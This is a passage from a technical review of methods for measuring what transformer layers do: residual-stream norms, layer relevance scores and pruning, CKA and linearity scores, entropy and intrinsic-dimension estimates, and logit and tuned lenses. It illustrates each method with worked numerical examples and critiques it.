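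These observations show that someone could often estimate a layer's position from its gains, but not that the model uses the gains as a code for position. Each layer has its own weights and runs at a fixed place in the sequence of layers, so it doesn't need a signal that identifies it. A more modest description is that the gains set how strongly each layer responds to the stream, and that training tends to produce larger gains at greater depth.

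The paper also tests a new design, likewise called LayerRoPE, which replaces the separate gains with shared ones, scaled and rotated according to depth. It applies them to each part's output as well as its input. A LayerRoPE model with 1.3 billion parameters ended with four times the stream variance of a standard model and 14 times that of a model with LayerNorm Scaling, but had a lower loss than both. By the paper's estimate, it could match the standard model's loss with 3.4 times less computation. In a series of very narrow models, LayerRoPE's loss kept falling almost steadily up to 512 layers, while the standard design's loss rose between 256 and 512.

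In a smaller model, scaling the gains without rotating them lowered perplexity from 21.59 to 20.80, about four fifths of the improvement from the full method, which reached 20.60. Most of the benefit in that model therefore came from adjusting magnitude with depth, which can be explained without assuming a code.

The results are evidence against the claim that a long stream is harmful in itself. One design improved training by controlling the stream's length and another by letting it grow further, and both gave layers better control over the size of what they write. The two views therefore disagree less than their labels suggest. Each paper promotes its own design, and LayerRoPE's main comparisons do not include Figliolia and Millidge's, so there is no direct test between the two. A rising curve of stream norms in a trained model is compatible with either view.

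### Does a low relevance score mean an unimportant layer?

The relevance score became popular as a tool for pruning, which means removing parts of a trained model so that it takes less compute to run. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) ranks layers by Block Influence, which compares each layer's input with its output, and deletes the layers that change their input least. The paper reports that this simple method outperformed earlier pruning methods. Other researchers then used the same kind of score to make claims about how models work, such as that certain layers are unimportant for every task.

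Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested whether the score predicts the damage from removing a layer. They average it over every token $j$ in every text $i$ of a dataset:

$$\text{score}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{(i,j)},\, h_{l+1}^{(i,j)}\right)\right)$$

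Here $N$ is the number of texts and $n_i$ is the number of tokens in text $i$.

Such a score could be low for a layer that determines the model's answer. Suppose the stream is (10,0) and a layer adds (0,0.1). The stream turns by about half a degree, and the layer's score is 0.00005. A later layer then multiplies the second entry by 200, which gives (10,20). If the model answers "plural" whenever the second entry is larger than the first, its answer depends on the earlier layer's small addition, because without it the second entry would have stayed at zero.

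Hinostroza and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They prove that, for any dataset of distinct inputs with their correct answers and any small positive number ε, there is a left-to-right transformer that gets every answer right and whose lowest layer relevance score is exactly ε. Removing the layer with that score makes the transformer get every answer wrong.

The construction has two conditions. Later layers must amplify the small change, which the paper calls a snowball effect. Some dimensions of the stream must also be irrelevant to the answer, so that other layers can make large changes there and receive high scores. A simplified version from the proof, with numbers filled in, has three layers:

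| Step | Stream | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third entry | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first entry | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 multiplies the first entry by 101 and clears the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The model compares the first two entries and correctly chooses the first. Without layer 2, the stream ends as (0, 1, 0) and the model chooses the second. Layer 1 has a score of 0.99, but it changes the third entry, which doesn't affect the answer.

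The theorem is about specially built models. To find out how often trained models behave this way, Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from three open language models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They did not test the first two and last two layers, which are clearly important, leaving 28 layers to compare in each model.

The relevance score had a correlation of −0.46 with the change in accuracy in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher scores perfectly predicted larger drops. Squaring these values gives the share of the variation that the score accounts for, which is about 21%, 5% and 2%. These shares are low partly because the score hardly changes from one dataset to another, while the drop in accuracy from removing a layer changes a great deal, so no single ranking of layers could fit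 all ten datasets.

The researchers also ranked the layers by score and by the actual damage from removing them. A layer's two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases, compared with the 96.4% expected from two random rankings of 28 layers. Exact agreement is a strict requirement when removing any one of several layers causes almost the same small drop, so the share of substantial errors, 53.6%, is more useful.

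The relevance score fails most clearly on OLMo's layer 16. The layer's score is low, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average over the ten datasets and brought one science test, ARC-Challenge, down to chance level. Hinostroza and colleagues interpret this as a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify the layer's contribution, but a large drop alone doesn't show which later layers do this or how.

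They propose measuring the damage directly. If $A$ is the model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without layer $l$, and $g$ the accuracy of random guessing, the layer's relevance is

$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - g,\, 0)}{\max(A - g,\, 0)}$$

For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 58% on a test with a guessing rate of 25%, relevance is 1 − 33/55 = 0.4. A value of 0 means no change, and a negative value means the model did better without the layer.

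The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Gromov and colleagues pruned layers by cosine similarity and found that performance on reasoning tasks fell immediately, which suggested that these tasks need nearly all the layers. Hinostroza and colleagues pruned Llama 3 8B by accuracy instead, and the model still scored over 75% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with 22% of its layers removed.

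For pruning, the cosine score still has advantages. Calculating it while removing a quarter of Llama 3 8B took about 9 minutes, compared with 4.6 hours for the accuracy measure. The table shows the average accuracy on eight benchmarks after removing that quarter:

| How the layers were chosen | Separate pruned model for each task | One pruned model for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 70.0% | 70.0% |
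| Cosine score | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy after removal | 67.5% | 65.0% |

The accuracy measure reached 65.0% only when the researchers computed it on a mixture of data from all eight benchmarks. With general web text, the result fell to 50.2%, whereas the cosine score gave about 60% whatever text they used. The accuracy measure's lead in the first column is not surprising, since it selects layers by the same quantity that the benchmarks report.

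### The limits of removing layers

Removing a layer shows whether the model still works without it, but a drop in accuracy can have several causes. One is that later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Suppose a layer adds (5,0) to every token's vector in every text. Because the addition is always the same, removing it loses no information about the text. But later layers trained on vectors like (8,4) would receive (3,4) instead, so accuracy could still collapse.

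Some of this damage is easy to repair. Hinostroza and colleagues briefly trained pruned models further, which researchers call healing. With a quarter of the layers removed, models pruned by accuracy and by cosine had almost the same average scores after healing, 60.5 and 59.6 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Removing layers at random was competitive too. With half the layers removed, the selection method mattered again, and the averages were 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine and 20.5 for random removal. Healing may have adjusted the remaining layers to their new inputs, or taught them to do some of what the removed layers did, but the scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

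Replacing a vector with an average is less disruptive than removing it. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's stream with the average stream at that depth, which removes what is specific to the token but keeps what all tokens share. Doing the same to a layer's contribution would leave the constant (5,0) in place.

Other layers can also compensate for a missing one, or depend on it. If two layers write the same feature, removing either may do no harm, so both look unimportant, even though removing both would badly damage the model. Hinostroza and colleagues observed such dependencies when they pruned Mistral one step at a time and measured its accuracy on MathInstruct, a set of maths exercises. Layer 17 was moderately important at first and became highly important after later layers were removed. Removing the eight layers that looked least important at the start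 left an accuracy of 22%. When they measured importance again after each removal, they removed a different set of eight layers and accuracy was 44%.

The result also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct but by only 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy by about 25% on MathInstruct but reduced it by 6% on CodeAlpaca. Accuracy here means how often the model correctly predicted the last token of an example, so the improvement doesn't show that Mistral became better at mathematics.

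Removing layer 23 raised accuracy on MathInstruct, and so did removing certain other layers. Once layer 23 was gone, removing several of these no longer raised accuracy. The researchers conclude that these layers interacted badly with layer 23 and weren't harmful in themselves. A negative relevance value therefore describes a layer in combination with the others.

How a layer is disabled also affects the result. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, distinguishes between deleting a layer, replacing its weights with those of another layer, and exchanging the positions of two layers. Replacement tests whether another layer can perform its function, while exchange tests whether the order of the two layers matters, since both still run. Garcia measured how much each change altered the next-word probabilities and used the results to decide which layers to delete.

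In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers chosen by the replacement test did several times more harm than deleting layers chosen by the exchange test. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting either set did equal harm. Garcia also compared the exchange test with a common measure of similarity between whole layers. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the one layer selected by similarity raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer selected by exchange. With three layers deleted, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%. These results come from a single-author preprint, but they agree with the finding by Hinostroza and colleagues that similar vectors are a poor guide to which layers can be removed.

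### From importance to content

Even if we knew exactly how much each layer matters for each task, we still wouldn't know what any of them had learned. A 66% drop in accuracy is consistent with OLMo's layer 16 supplying facts, connecting words across a sentence, or writing a fixed vector that later layers rely on.

Comparing tasks narrows down what a layer might do, but only a little. A layer that matters for maths exercises but not for programming might handle numbers, the typical layout of the exercises, or the kind of token they end with.

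A layer can also have learned something without being important. If two layers both detect plural nouns, each may have a relevance of zero because the model can still use the other when one is removed. To establish that a layer has learned to detect plurals, researchers would have to show that its contribution makes the distinction between singular and plural easier to recover from the stream. They would then have to remove only that distinction from the layer's contribution and check whether the model starts to choose the wrong verb forms.

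## Comparing whole layers with one another

The relevance score follows one token through one layer and then averages the results. Other measures treat a layer's vectors for many inputs as a cloud of points and compare the clouds at different depths. Each input can be a token or a whole text, which researchers usually represent by the last token's vector or the average over all tokens.

### Linear CKA, Procrustes and linear maps

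Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two layers through their tables of dot products. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, describe the linear version. Put one layer's vectors in a matrix $X$, with a row for each input, and the other layer's vectors for the same inputs in $Y$. Subtract the average row from each matrix, then compute the tables $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each table read as one long vector:

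$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Suppose three inputs have the vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,−1), which already average to zero. Their table of dot products has 1, 1 and 2 on the diagonal and 0, −1 and −1 for the three pairs. A second layer triples the first entry of each vector, giving (3,0), (0,1) and (−3,−1). Its table has 9, 1 and 10 on the diagonal and 0, −9 and −1 for the pairs. Each pair appears twice in a table, so the products of matching entries add up to 9 + 1 + 20 + 2 × (0 + 9 + 1) = 50. The tables' norms are √10 and √346, whose product is about 58.8, so CKA is 50/58.8 = 0.85.

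If the second layer instead rotated every vector by 90 degrees and doubled it, every entry in the table would be four times as large and CKA would be 1. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling a layer's vectors leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it.

Two related measures fit one cloud to the other. A Procrustes comparison, as Wu and Khosla (2026) describe it in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, looks for the rotation or reflection that brings the clouds closest together. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, allow any matrix $A$:

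$$\text{linearity score} = 1 - \min_A \|\tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y}\|^2$$

Here $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ are the centred matrices, each divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Restricting $A$ to rotations and reflections turns this into a Procrustes score. The last column in the table is the cosine between an input's vectors in the two layers, averaged over the three inputs:

| Second layer | CKA | Procrustes | Linearity | Average cosine |
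|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 90 degrees and doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First entry tripled | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.96 |

A linear probe can undo stretching as well as rotation, so a CKA below 1 doesn't mean that a layer has lost or gained information.

Both CKA and the linearity score can be misleadingly high when there are few inputs. With three inputs and two entries per vector, some matrix always fits perfectly, so the linearity score would be 1 even if the second layer's vectors were random. The problem is milder for CKA, where unrelated layers look alike because every input has a positive dot product with itself in both tables. For random vectors with $d$ entries and $n$ inputs, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 768 entries, that is 0.88 for 100 inputs and 0.07 for 10,000.

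CKA can also go wrong when a few vectors are very long. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu cite earlier work that found it sensitive to outliers and sometimes counterintuitive. The formula squares dot products, so a vector's influence grows with the fourth power of its length. Gahtan and colleagues found that the first token's vector in Llama 3.1 8B peaks at 310 times the length of the others. If one of 10,000 random inputs has a vector that much longer than the rest in both layers, CKA rises from 0.07 to more than 0.99, even though the layers' other vectors are still unrelated.

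### Why neighbouring layers look alike

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu propose subtracting each layer's average vector and using the average cosine instead. This would be a poor choice if layers rotated their vectors, as the table's first row shows. They argue that transformer layers hardly rotate them, because each layer adds its output to the stream instead of replacing it.

In DeiT-S, a transformer that classifies images, CKA and average cosine similarity between each layer and the last one rose along similar curves. In a simpler nine-layer network trained on handwritten digits with skip connections, both measures tracked how accurate the final classifier was when applied to each layer. When the same network was trained without skip connections, CKA matched neither the cosine similarity nor the accuracy.

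The evidence that CKA and average cosine similarity agree comes from image models. Language models have the same skip connections, but in many of them the first token's vector also has a very large norm. This one vector can dominate CKA, but it is only one of thousands in the average cosine.

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu also prove that a vector's similarity to its final version rises steadily with depth, provided that training has taught the network to move vectors along the shortest path. Such a rise does not require training, though. If a stream is the sum of $L$ unrelated contributions of equal length, its cosine with the final stream after $l$ of them is

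$$\cos(h_l, h_L) = \sqrt{l/L}$$

That gives 0.5 a quarter of the way through and 0.9 after 81% of the layers. The curve is expected to rise even without learning, so only its shape can be evidence of learning. When DeiT-S was trained on CIFAR-10, a small image collection, its later layers were all very similar to one another. When it was trained on the much larger ImageNet, similarity fell off quickly from layer to layer throughout the network. The architecture was the same, so skip connections alone can't explain the difference.

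The same caution applies to the linearity score. When Razzhigaev and colleagues tested left-to-right models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, adjacent layers scored about 0.99, which suggested that each layer does little more than multiply its input by a matrix. But the score fell considerably when they subtracted each layer's input from its output, leaving only the layer's contribution. They attribute part of the high score to the small size of these contributions.

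This effect can be large because $A$ is allowed to copy the input. If a layer's contribution is unrelated to the stream and its norm is $r$ times the stream's after centring, copying leaves a share $r^2/(1+r^2)$ of the output unexplained. For $r = 0.1$ this share is 1%, so the score is at least 0.99 even if the layer adds only noise. To learn whether the contribution itself is linear in the input, researchers need to compute the score for the contribution alone.

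An average can also hide rare exceptions. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the best linear map fitted most tokens well but a few very poorly. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the poorly fitted tokens may strongly influence the model's behaviour.

The researchers also tried to change the similarity directly by training small models based on the Mistral design with an extra penalty that pushed the cosine between neighbouring layers towards 1. The contributions of these layers became less linear, and the larger model's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. The researchers hypothesise that the model made up for the forced similarity with more non-linear processing. Similarity and linearity can evidently move in opposite directions, so one can't be used as a measure of the other.

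### Entropy, curvature and typing errors

Instead of comparing two layers, researchers can describe the shape of each layer's cloud and plot the result against depth. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, bring together seven measures of this kind. Several of them use matrix entropy, which measures how evenly the vectors spread over different directions. It starts from the same table of dot products as CKA, but without centring. The table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the total squared length along each of a set of directions at right angles to one another. Dividing them by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and in the version that Skean and colleagues mostly use, the entropy is

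$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Raising $e$ to the power $S$ turns the entropy into an effective number of directions. For two vectors of length 1:

| Cosine between them | Shares | Entropy | Effective directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |

Prompt entropy applies this formula to the tokens of one text. Dataset entropy applies it to many texts, each represented by the average of its token vectors.

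Curvature measures how sharply the path from one token's vector to the next turns. If $v_k$ is the step from token $k$ to token $k+1$ in a text of $T$ tokens, the average curvature is

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{k=1}^{T-2} \arccos\left(\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\|v_k\|\,\|v_{k+1}\|}\right)$$

A straight path has a curvature of 0 degrees. The natural baseline is 120 degrees rather than 90 because two consecutive steps share a token, which ends one step and starts the next. For unrelated vectors of equal length, this makes the cosine between the steps −1/2.

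The remaining measures test whether corrupting a text changes a layer's vectors. Skean and colleagues make two corrupted copies of each text by splitting words and inserting typing errors, which might turn "jumps" into "wEmps". InfoNCE is a loss that falls when the two copies lie close together and far from other texts. LiDAR compares the spread among copies of the same text with the spread between texts. DiME uses matrix entropy to compare true pairs of copies with random pairs. All three measure resistance to typing errors, which a layer can have without being sensitive to meaning.

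In the left-to-right Pythia models, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. In BERT it stays high throughout, and in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, it changes less across layers. Skean and colleagues interpret the drop as compression, in which the model discards unnecessary detail, and link it to left-to-right training. As further evidence, they found a similar drop in an image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture, but not in four image models trained in other ways.

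The enormous first token is a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop, because prompt entropy is computed without first scaling the token vectors to the same length. If 99 vectors of length 1 point in unrelated directions, the effective number of directions is 99. Adding one vector of length 310 reduces it to 1.01, because nearly all the squared length now lies in one direction. This reduction involves no compression by the model, since the other 99 vectors have not changed.

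Two further results fit this explanation. Skean and colleagues measured entropy inside the layers and found the large drop after the additions to the residual stream, while the outputs of attention and the MLP before addition often showed only mild compression. An oversized vector would produce this pattern by persisting in the stream. BERT, which rescales its stream twice per layer, has no such drop. Recalculating the entropy without the first token, or with all token vectors scaled to the same length, would show how much compression remains.

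### Middle layers on practical tasks

Skean and colleagues also tested how useful each layer's vectors are for 32 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, and the tasks included classifying texts, grouping them by topic and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In nearly every task some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

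Part of this advantage comes from choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results. If all 24 layers of a model were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, some earlier layer would beat the last one 96% of the time. But chance is unlikely to produce average gains of 16%, or to put the best layer near the middle so often. Middle layers plausibly do better because the last layers specialise in the training task, so their vectors suit next-word prediction better than grouping texts by topic.

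Compression does not seem necessary for the effect. BERT's middle layers beat its last layer too, although its entropy hardly dips.

Skean and colleagues then checked which measures track task performance from layer to layer. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a strong one and also detects curved relationships. In Pythia 410M, all the measures were strongly related to performance, especially DiME, curvature and InfoNCE. In BERT, LiDAR and dataset entropy had the strongest relationship, so the best measure for choosing a layer in Pythia is not the best one for BERT.

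Surprisingly, higher scores in Pythia went with worse performance for every measure except InfoNCE. DiME and LiDAR are meant to be high when corrupted copies of a text stay close together, so by these two scores, the layers that best resisted typing errors were among the least useful for the tasks.

A strong correlation is also easier to get here than it looks, because Pythia 410M has only 24 layers and both the measures and the task scores change smoothly with depth. Any curve that peaks or dips near the middle will correlate with task scores that peak there. One such curve is a layer's distance from the middle of the model, which requires no measurement. Comparing each measure with this distance would show what the measure adds.

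### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. A curved line in three-dimensional space has dimension 1, and a crumpled sheet of paper has dimension 2. Many studies have found that estimates of this number rise in a network's early layers and fall in later ones. Some researchers interpret the rise as a phase in which the model forms abstractions.

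The common estimators use distances between neighbours. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, the simplest estimate at that point is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{1}{\ln(T_2/T_1)}$$

In a high-dimensional cloud of points, the volume around a point grows so quickly with distance that the second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than the nearest. A ratio near 1 between these two distances therefore indicates a high dimension. Researchers combine the estimates from all points, and some versions of the method use more distant neighbours.

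Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these estimates do not track the true dimension, not even in relative terms. Their proof relies on a limit, present in nearly all standard network layers, on how much a layer can stretch the distance between two points. Such a layer can bend or flatten a cloud of points but can't turn a line into a sheet, so the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Yet when they ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B and compared the last tokens' vectors, the estimates rose.

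An even simpler objection for language models is that text consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so prompts can produce only separate points. A set of separate points has dimension 0 at every layer.

The estimated dimension of a cloud of points can rise from one layer to the next while its true dimension stays fixed. If the points lie on a ribbon 0.001 wide and are about 0.1 apart, the ribbon looks like a line and the estimate is close to 1. A layer that stretches the width a thousandfold makes the second direction visible, so the estimate rises to about 2, even though the ribbon already had two dimensions. Researchers could therefore still use the estimates to describe the cloud at a particular scale, as long as they don't claim that a layer has created new dimensions.

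Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of this pattern. In the early layers, distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. For example, adding 10 to distances of 1 and 2 gives 11 and 12, which raises the estimate from 1.4 to 11.5. Longer vectors alone can't explain the rise, since doubling every vector leaves the ratio between the distances unchanged. The estimates closely followed a matrix entropy calculated across prompts, which also rose early and fell later. They conclude that intrinsic dimension estimates probably reflect how evenly variance spreads over directions, though nobody has yet derived the match between the two curves mathematically.

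This entropy rises in the early layers, whereas the prompt entropy that Skean and colleagues measured in Pythia falls towards the middle. The two results are compatible because the first entropy is calculated from the last tokens of many texts and the second from all the tokens of a single text. A layer can push different texts apart while the tokens within each text become more alike. A layer's entropy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which vectors were used to calculate it.

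### Embedding models and base models

A single number for a whole cloud of vectors can also hide disagreement about which vectors are closest together. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models using the rank correlation between their tables of distances. Over all pairs of sentences from web text, the correlation was about 0.53, but in the smallest neighbourhoods, which covered 0.5% of the sentences, it was only about 0.10. The models broadly agreed on which sentences were far apart, but agreed much less on which of several similar sentences were closest. Some of the gap may arise because a narrow range of distances tends to lower correlations. Two layers of one model could show the same pattern.

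*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) therefore keeps three measurements separate. The first finds the main directions in each layer's cloud and measures the angles between one layer's directions and another's. The second, retention, lists each input's nearest neighbours in two adjacent layers and divides the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists are A, B, C, D and A, B, C, E, retention is 3/5 = 0.6. The third groups inputs that lie close together and measures how well each layer's groups match those in the last layer.

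They applied these measurements to 31 models, using the texts from 30 MTEB tasks. The models were 13 embedding models built on encoders like BERT, 12 embedding models built on left-to-right models, and 6 base models without such additional training. The table shows how far through the network the path of main directions bends most, and how much neighbour retention increases from the first third of the layers to the last:

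| Type of model | Sharpest bend | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder embedding models | 56% of depth | +0.015 |
| Left-to-right embedding models | 89% | +0.144 |
| Base models | 78% | +0.121 |

In left-to-right models, the nearest neighbours of a representation change less towards the last layers, while in encoders they change at a similar rate throughout. Jiang, Yang and Tam connect this to earlier findings that encoders do most of their processing in the middle layers. Much of the pattern could also arise because the residual stream in Llama-type models grows, so later layers change its direction less and neighbours tend to stay the same. Comparing each model with an untrained copy would help to separate the two explanations.

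The three measurements also predicted the performance of embedding models moderately well. Across the 25 models, the rank correlation with benchmark scores, averaged over the 30 tasks, was 0.64 for the distance between the main directions of the first and last layers, 0.58 for late neighbour retention and 0.52 for agreement with the final groups. A company could use these measurements to shortlist models for unlabelled texts.

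It is less clear whether the strongest of the three scores works because it measures how far the representations move. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared angles, with one angle for each direction needed to cover 95% of the last layer's variance. If every angle is 1 radian, a model with 100 directions has a distance of 10 and a model with 400 has a distance of 20. The score may therefore partly reward models whose final vectors spread over more directions. Jiang, Yang and Tam acknowledge that they did not compare their scores with other methods that need no labels.

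A measurement that helps to choose between models may be useless for choosing between layers. The same researchers removed layers from five models, without further training, and tested them on three tasks. The first and last three layers were off limits. Removing 20% of the remaining layers had these effects on the average task score:

| Layers removed | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Those whose groups best match the last layer's | −6.1% |
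| Random layers | −12.1% |
| Those with the highest neighbour retention | −15.5% |
| Those whose main directions move and bend least | −21.3% |

When only 10% of the layers were removed, choosing them at random gave the best average. Neighbour retention was therefore worse than chance at finding dispensable layers, even though it had a correlation of 0.58 with the quality of whole models. High retention, like a low relevance score, does not show that later layers can function without a layer's contribution.

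### The same score for different changes

These measures can help locate a large change in a model or choose a layer to try for a task, but they do not show which property changed. In the CKA example, suppose the first entry of each vector stands for grammatical number and the second for tense. Tripling the first entry makes the difference between singular and plural more prominent, while tripling the second does the same for tense, yet CKA is 0.85 in both cases. The Procrustes score, the linearity score and the average cosine are also identical.

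Carefully chosen inputs can supply part of the missing information. Wu and Khosla gave one model the original sentences and another model versions with one property changed at a time, then measured how much the agreement between the models fell. Changing logical scope (what a word such as "not" or "every" applies to) reduced agreement much more than changing syntax, the roles in an event or discourse structure. Researchers could compare two layers of one model in the same way, changing only grammatical number or only tense, to find out which of the two distinctions the layers treat differently.

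## Scoring how much of the task is solved at each depth

To score a layer on the model's own task, researchers stop the computation at that layer and try to recover the hidden or next token from its vectors. Unlike the measures for comparing whole layers, this method checks the result against a right answer. The score depends on the layer and on how researchers read its vectors.

### Two ways to read a layer early

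One method keeps the model fixed and trains a new classifier on its vectors to predict the correct tokens, much as a probe is trained to predict linguistic properties.

The other method uses the model's own unembedding, $W_U$. This is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 and Csordás and colleagues applied to Llama. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, prefer a corrected version by Belrose and colleagues called the tuned lens, which first passes the stream through a matrix $A_l$ and adds a constant vector $b_l$:

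$$\text{logit lens: } \text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U \qquad\qquad \text{tuned lens: } \text{Norm}(h_l A_l + b_l)\,W_U$$

Each layer has its own $A_l$ and $b_l$. Training adjusts them to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, while the model stays fixed.

Suppose the unembedding scores "river" by the first entry of the stream and "road" by the second. The final stream is (3,1), so the model predicts "river". One layer earlier the stream was (1,3), and the last layer swaps the two entries in every text. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "road" at the earlier layer, although the stream already held the information needed to predict "river". A tuned lens can learn the swap and give "river".

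| Method | What researchers train | Target | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | A classifier for each layer | The correct token | A simple classifier can find the answer if it is there |
| Logit lens | Nothing | None | The layer already uses the final layer's coordinates |
| Tuned lens | A matrix and a vector for each layer | The model's final probabilities | One such correction works for all texts |

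The choice of lens makes a large difference in the middle of a model. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a decoding accuracy there of about 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear lens.

A learned correction can also perform steps that the model has not yet performed at that layer. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the tuned lens may hide intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output. When a model is asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, a middle layer might represent France but nothing about money. A tuned lens trained on enough such questions could learn to turn "France" into "euro" by itself.

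### Accuracy per token in a six-layer BERT

Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, used the first method on BERT-6, a six-layer BERT that they trained on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. They are in the same group as Halevi and colleagues, and they call layers "blocks". At each depth, they connected the 768 numbers for a token to 30,522 outputs, one per vocabulary entry, and trained these connections to recover the selected tokens.

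The score is accuracy per token (APT), the share of a token's selected occurrences that the classifier recovers. It is averaged over all vocabulary tokens that occur in the test data. The gains in the table are differences between successive averages.

| Read after | Average APT | Gain | Average of the 50 best tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.037 | | 0.123 |
| Block 1 | 0.085 | 0.048 | 0.366 |
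| Block 2 | 0.170 | 0.085 | 0.585 |
| Block 3 | 0.202 | 0.032 | 0.628 |
| Block 4 | 0.227 | 0.025 | 0.682 |
| Block 5 | 0.284 | 0.057 | 0.715 |
| Block 6 | 0.310 | 0.026 | 0.731 |

Average APT weights each distinct token equally, so BERT-6's average of 0.31 is not the share of selected words it recovers in a text. For example, if a model recovered "the" in 900 of 1,000 cases and "biologist" in 1 of 10, its average APT would be 0.5, but its share of correct answers would be 901/1,010, or 89%. APT tends to be lower for rare tokens, and the average gives these difficult tokens a great deal of weight. The advantage is that a classifier that always answers "the" scores close to zero.

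The best tokens also improve earlier. After block 2, the 50 best have reached 80% of their final score, compared with 55% for the average token. Most of the later improvement therefore comes from tokens that are harder for BERT-6.

The study doesn't give a baseline for interpreting the first rows. BERT's training task leaves 10% of the selected tokens unchanged, and Tzach and colleagues count these in the score. Copying the visible token would therefore earn an APT of 0.10 without using any context. The embedding contains no context, so its score of 0.037 probably comes from copying. The figure for the 50 best tokens supports this. If the classifier always copied visible tokens and answered every mask with the same common word, that word would score 0.90 and the other 49 would score 0.10, for an average of 0.116, which is close to the reported 0.123.

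The average score after block 1 is 0.085, which is below what perfect copying would give, but the best tokens score 0.366, which shows that some context is already available by then. Copying could also account for up to 0.10 of the final score of 0.31. Scoring only the masked tokens would show how much of the score comes from copying.

The method comes from the group's earlier paper on images, *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi* (Koresh, Gross and colleagues, 2025). They trained a new classifier at each depth of a seven-layer image transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. Accuracy rose from 0.464 after the first layer to 0.811 after the seventh, and the gain shrank with each layer, from 0.112 at the second to 0.014 at the last. The original full model scored 0.809, so the new classifier at the last layer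 did as well as the one it replaced.

BERT-6 doesn't follow this smooth pattern, because block 5 adds more than either block 3 or block 4. The differences are probably not noise, since Tzach and colleagues report a standard deviation of around 1% over at least five samples, but they come from one small architecture.

The curve also depends on the task. Tzach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-6 on FewRel, where the model chooses which of 64 relations holds between two things mentioned in a sentence. A classifier after block 1 reached an accuracy of 0.47, and one after block 6 reached 0.64. The first block gives 73% of the final accuracy on FewRel, but only 27% of the final average APT, so a claim that a layer "has solved half the task" needs to specify the task and the score.

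### How accuracy rises when information cannot

In a trained model with fixed weights, each block computes its output from the vectors it receives. It can't create information about a hidden word that its input lacked. If $Y$ is the hidden word and $H_l$ contains the vectors of all tokens at depth $l$, information theory guarantees that

$$I(Y; H_{l+1}) \le I(Y; H_l)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vectors reduces uncertainty about the word. It cannot increase with depth, yet average APT rises more than eightfold.

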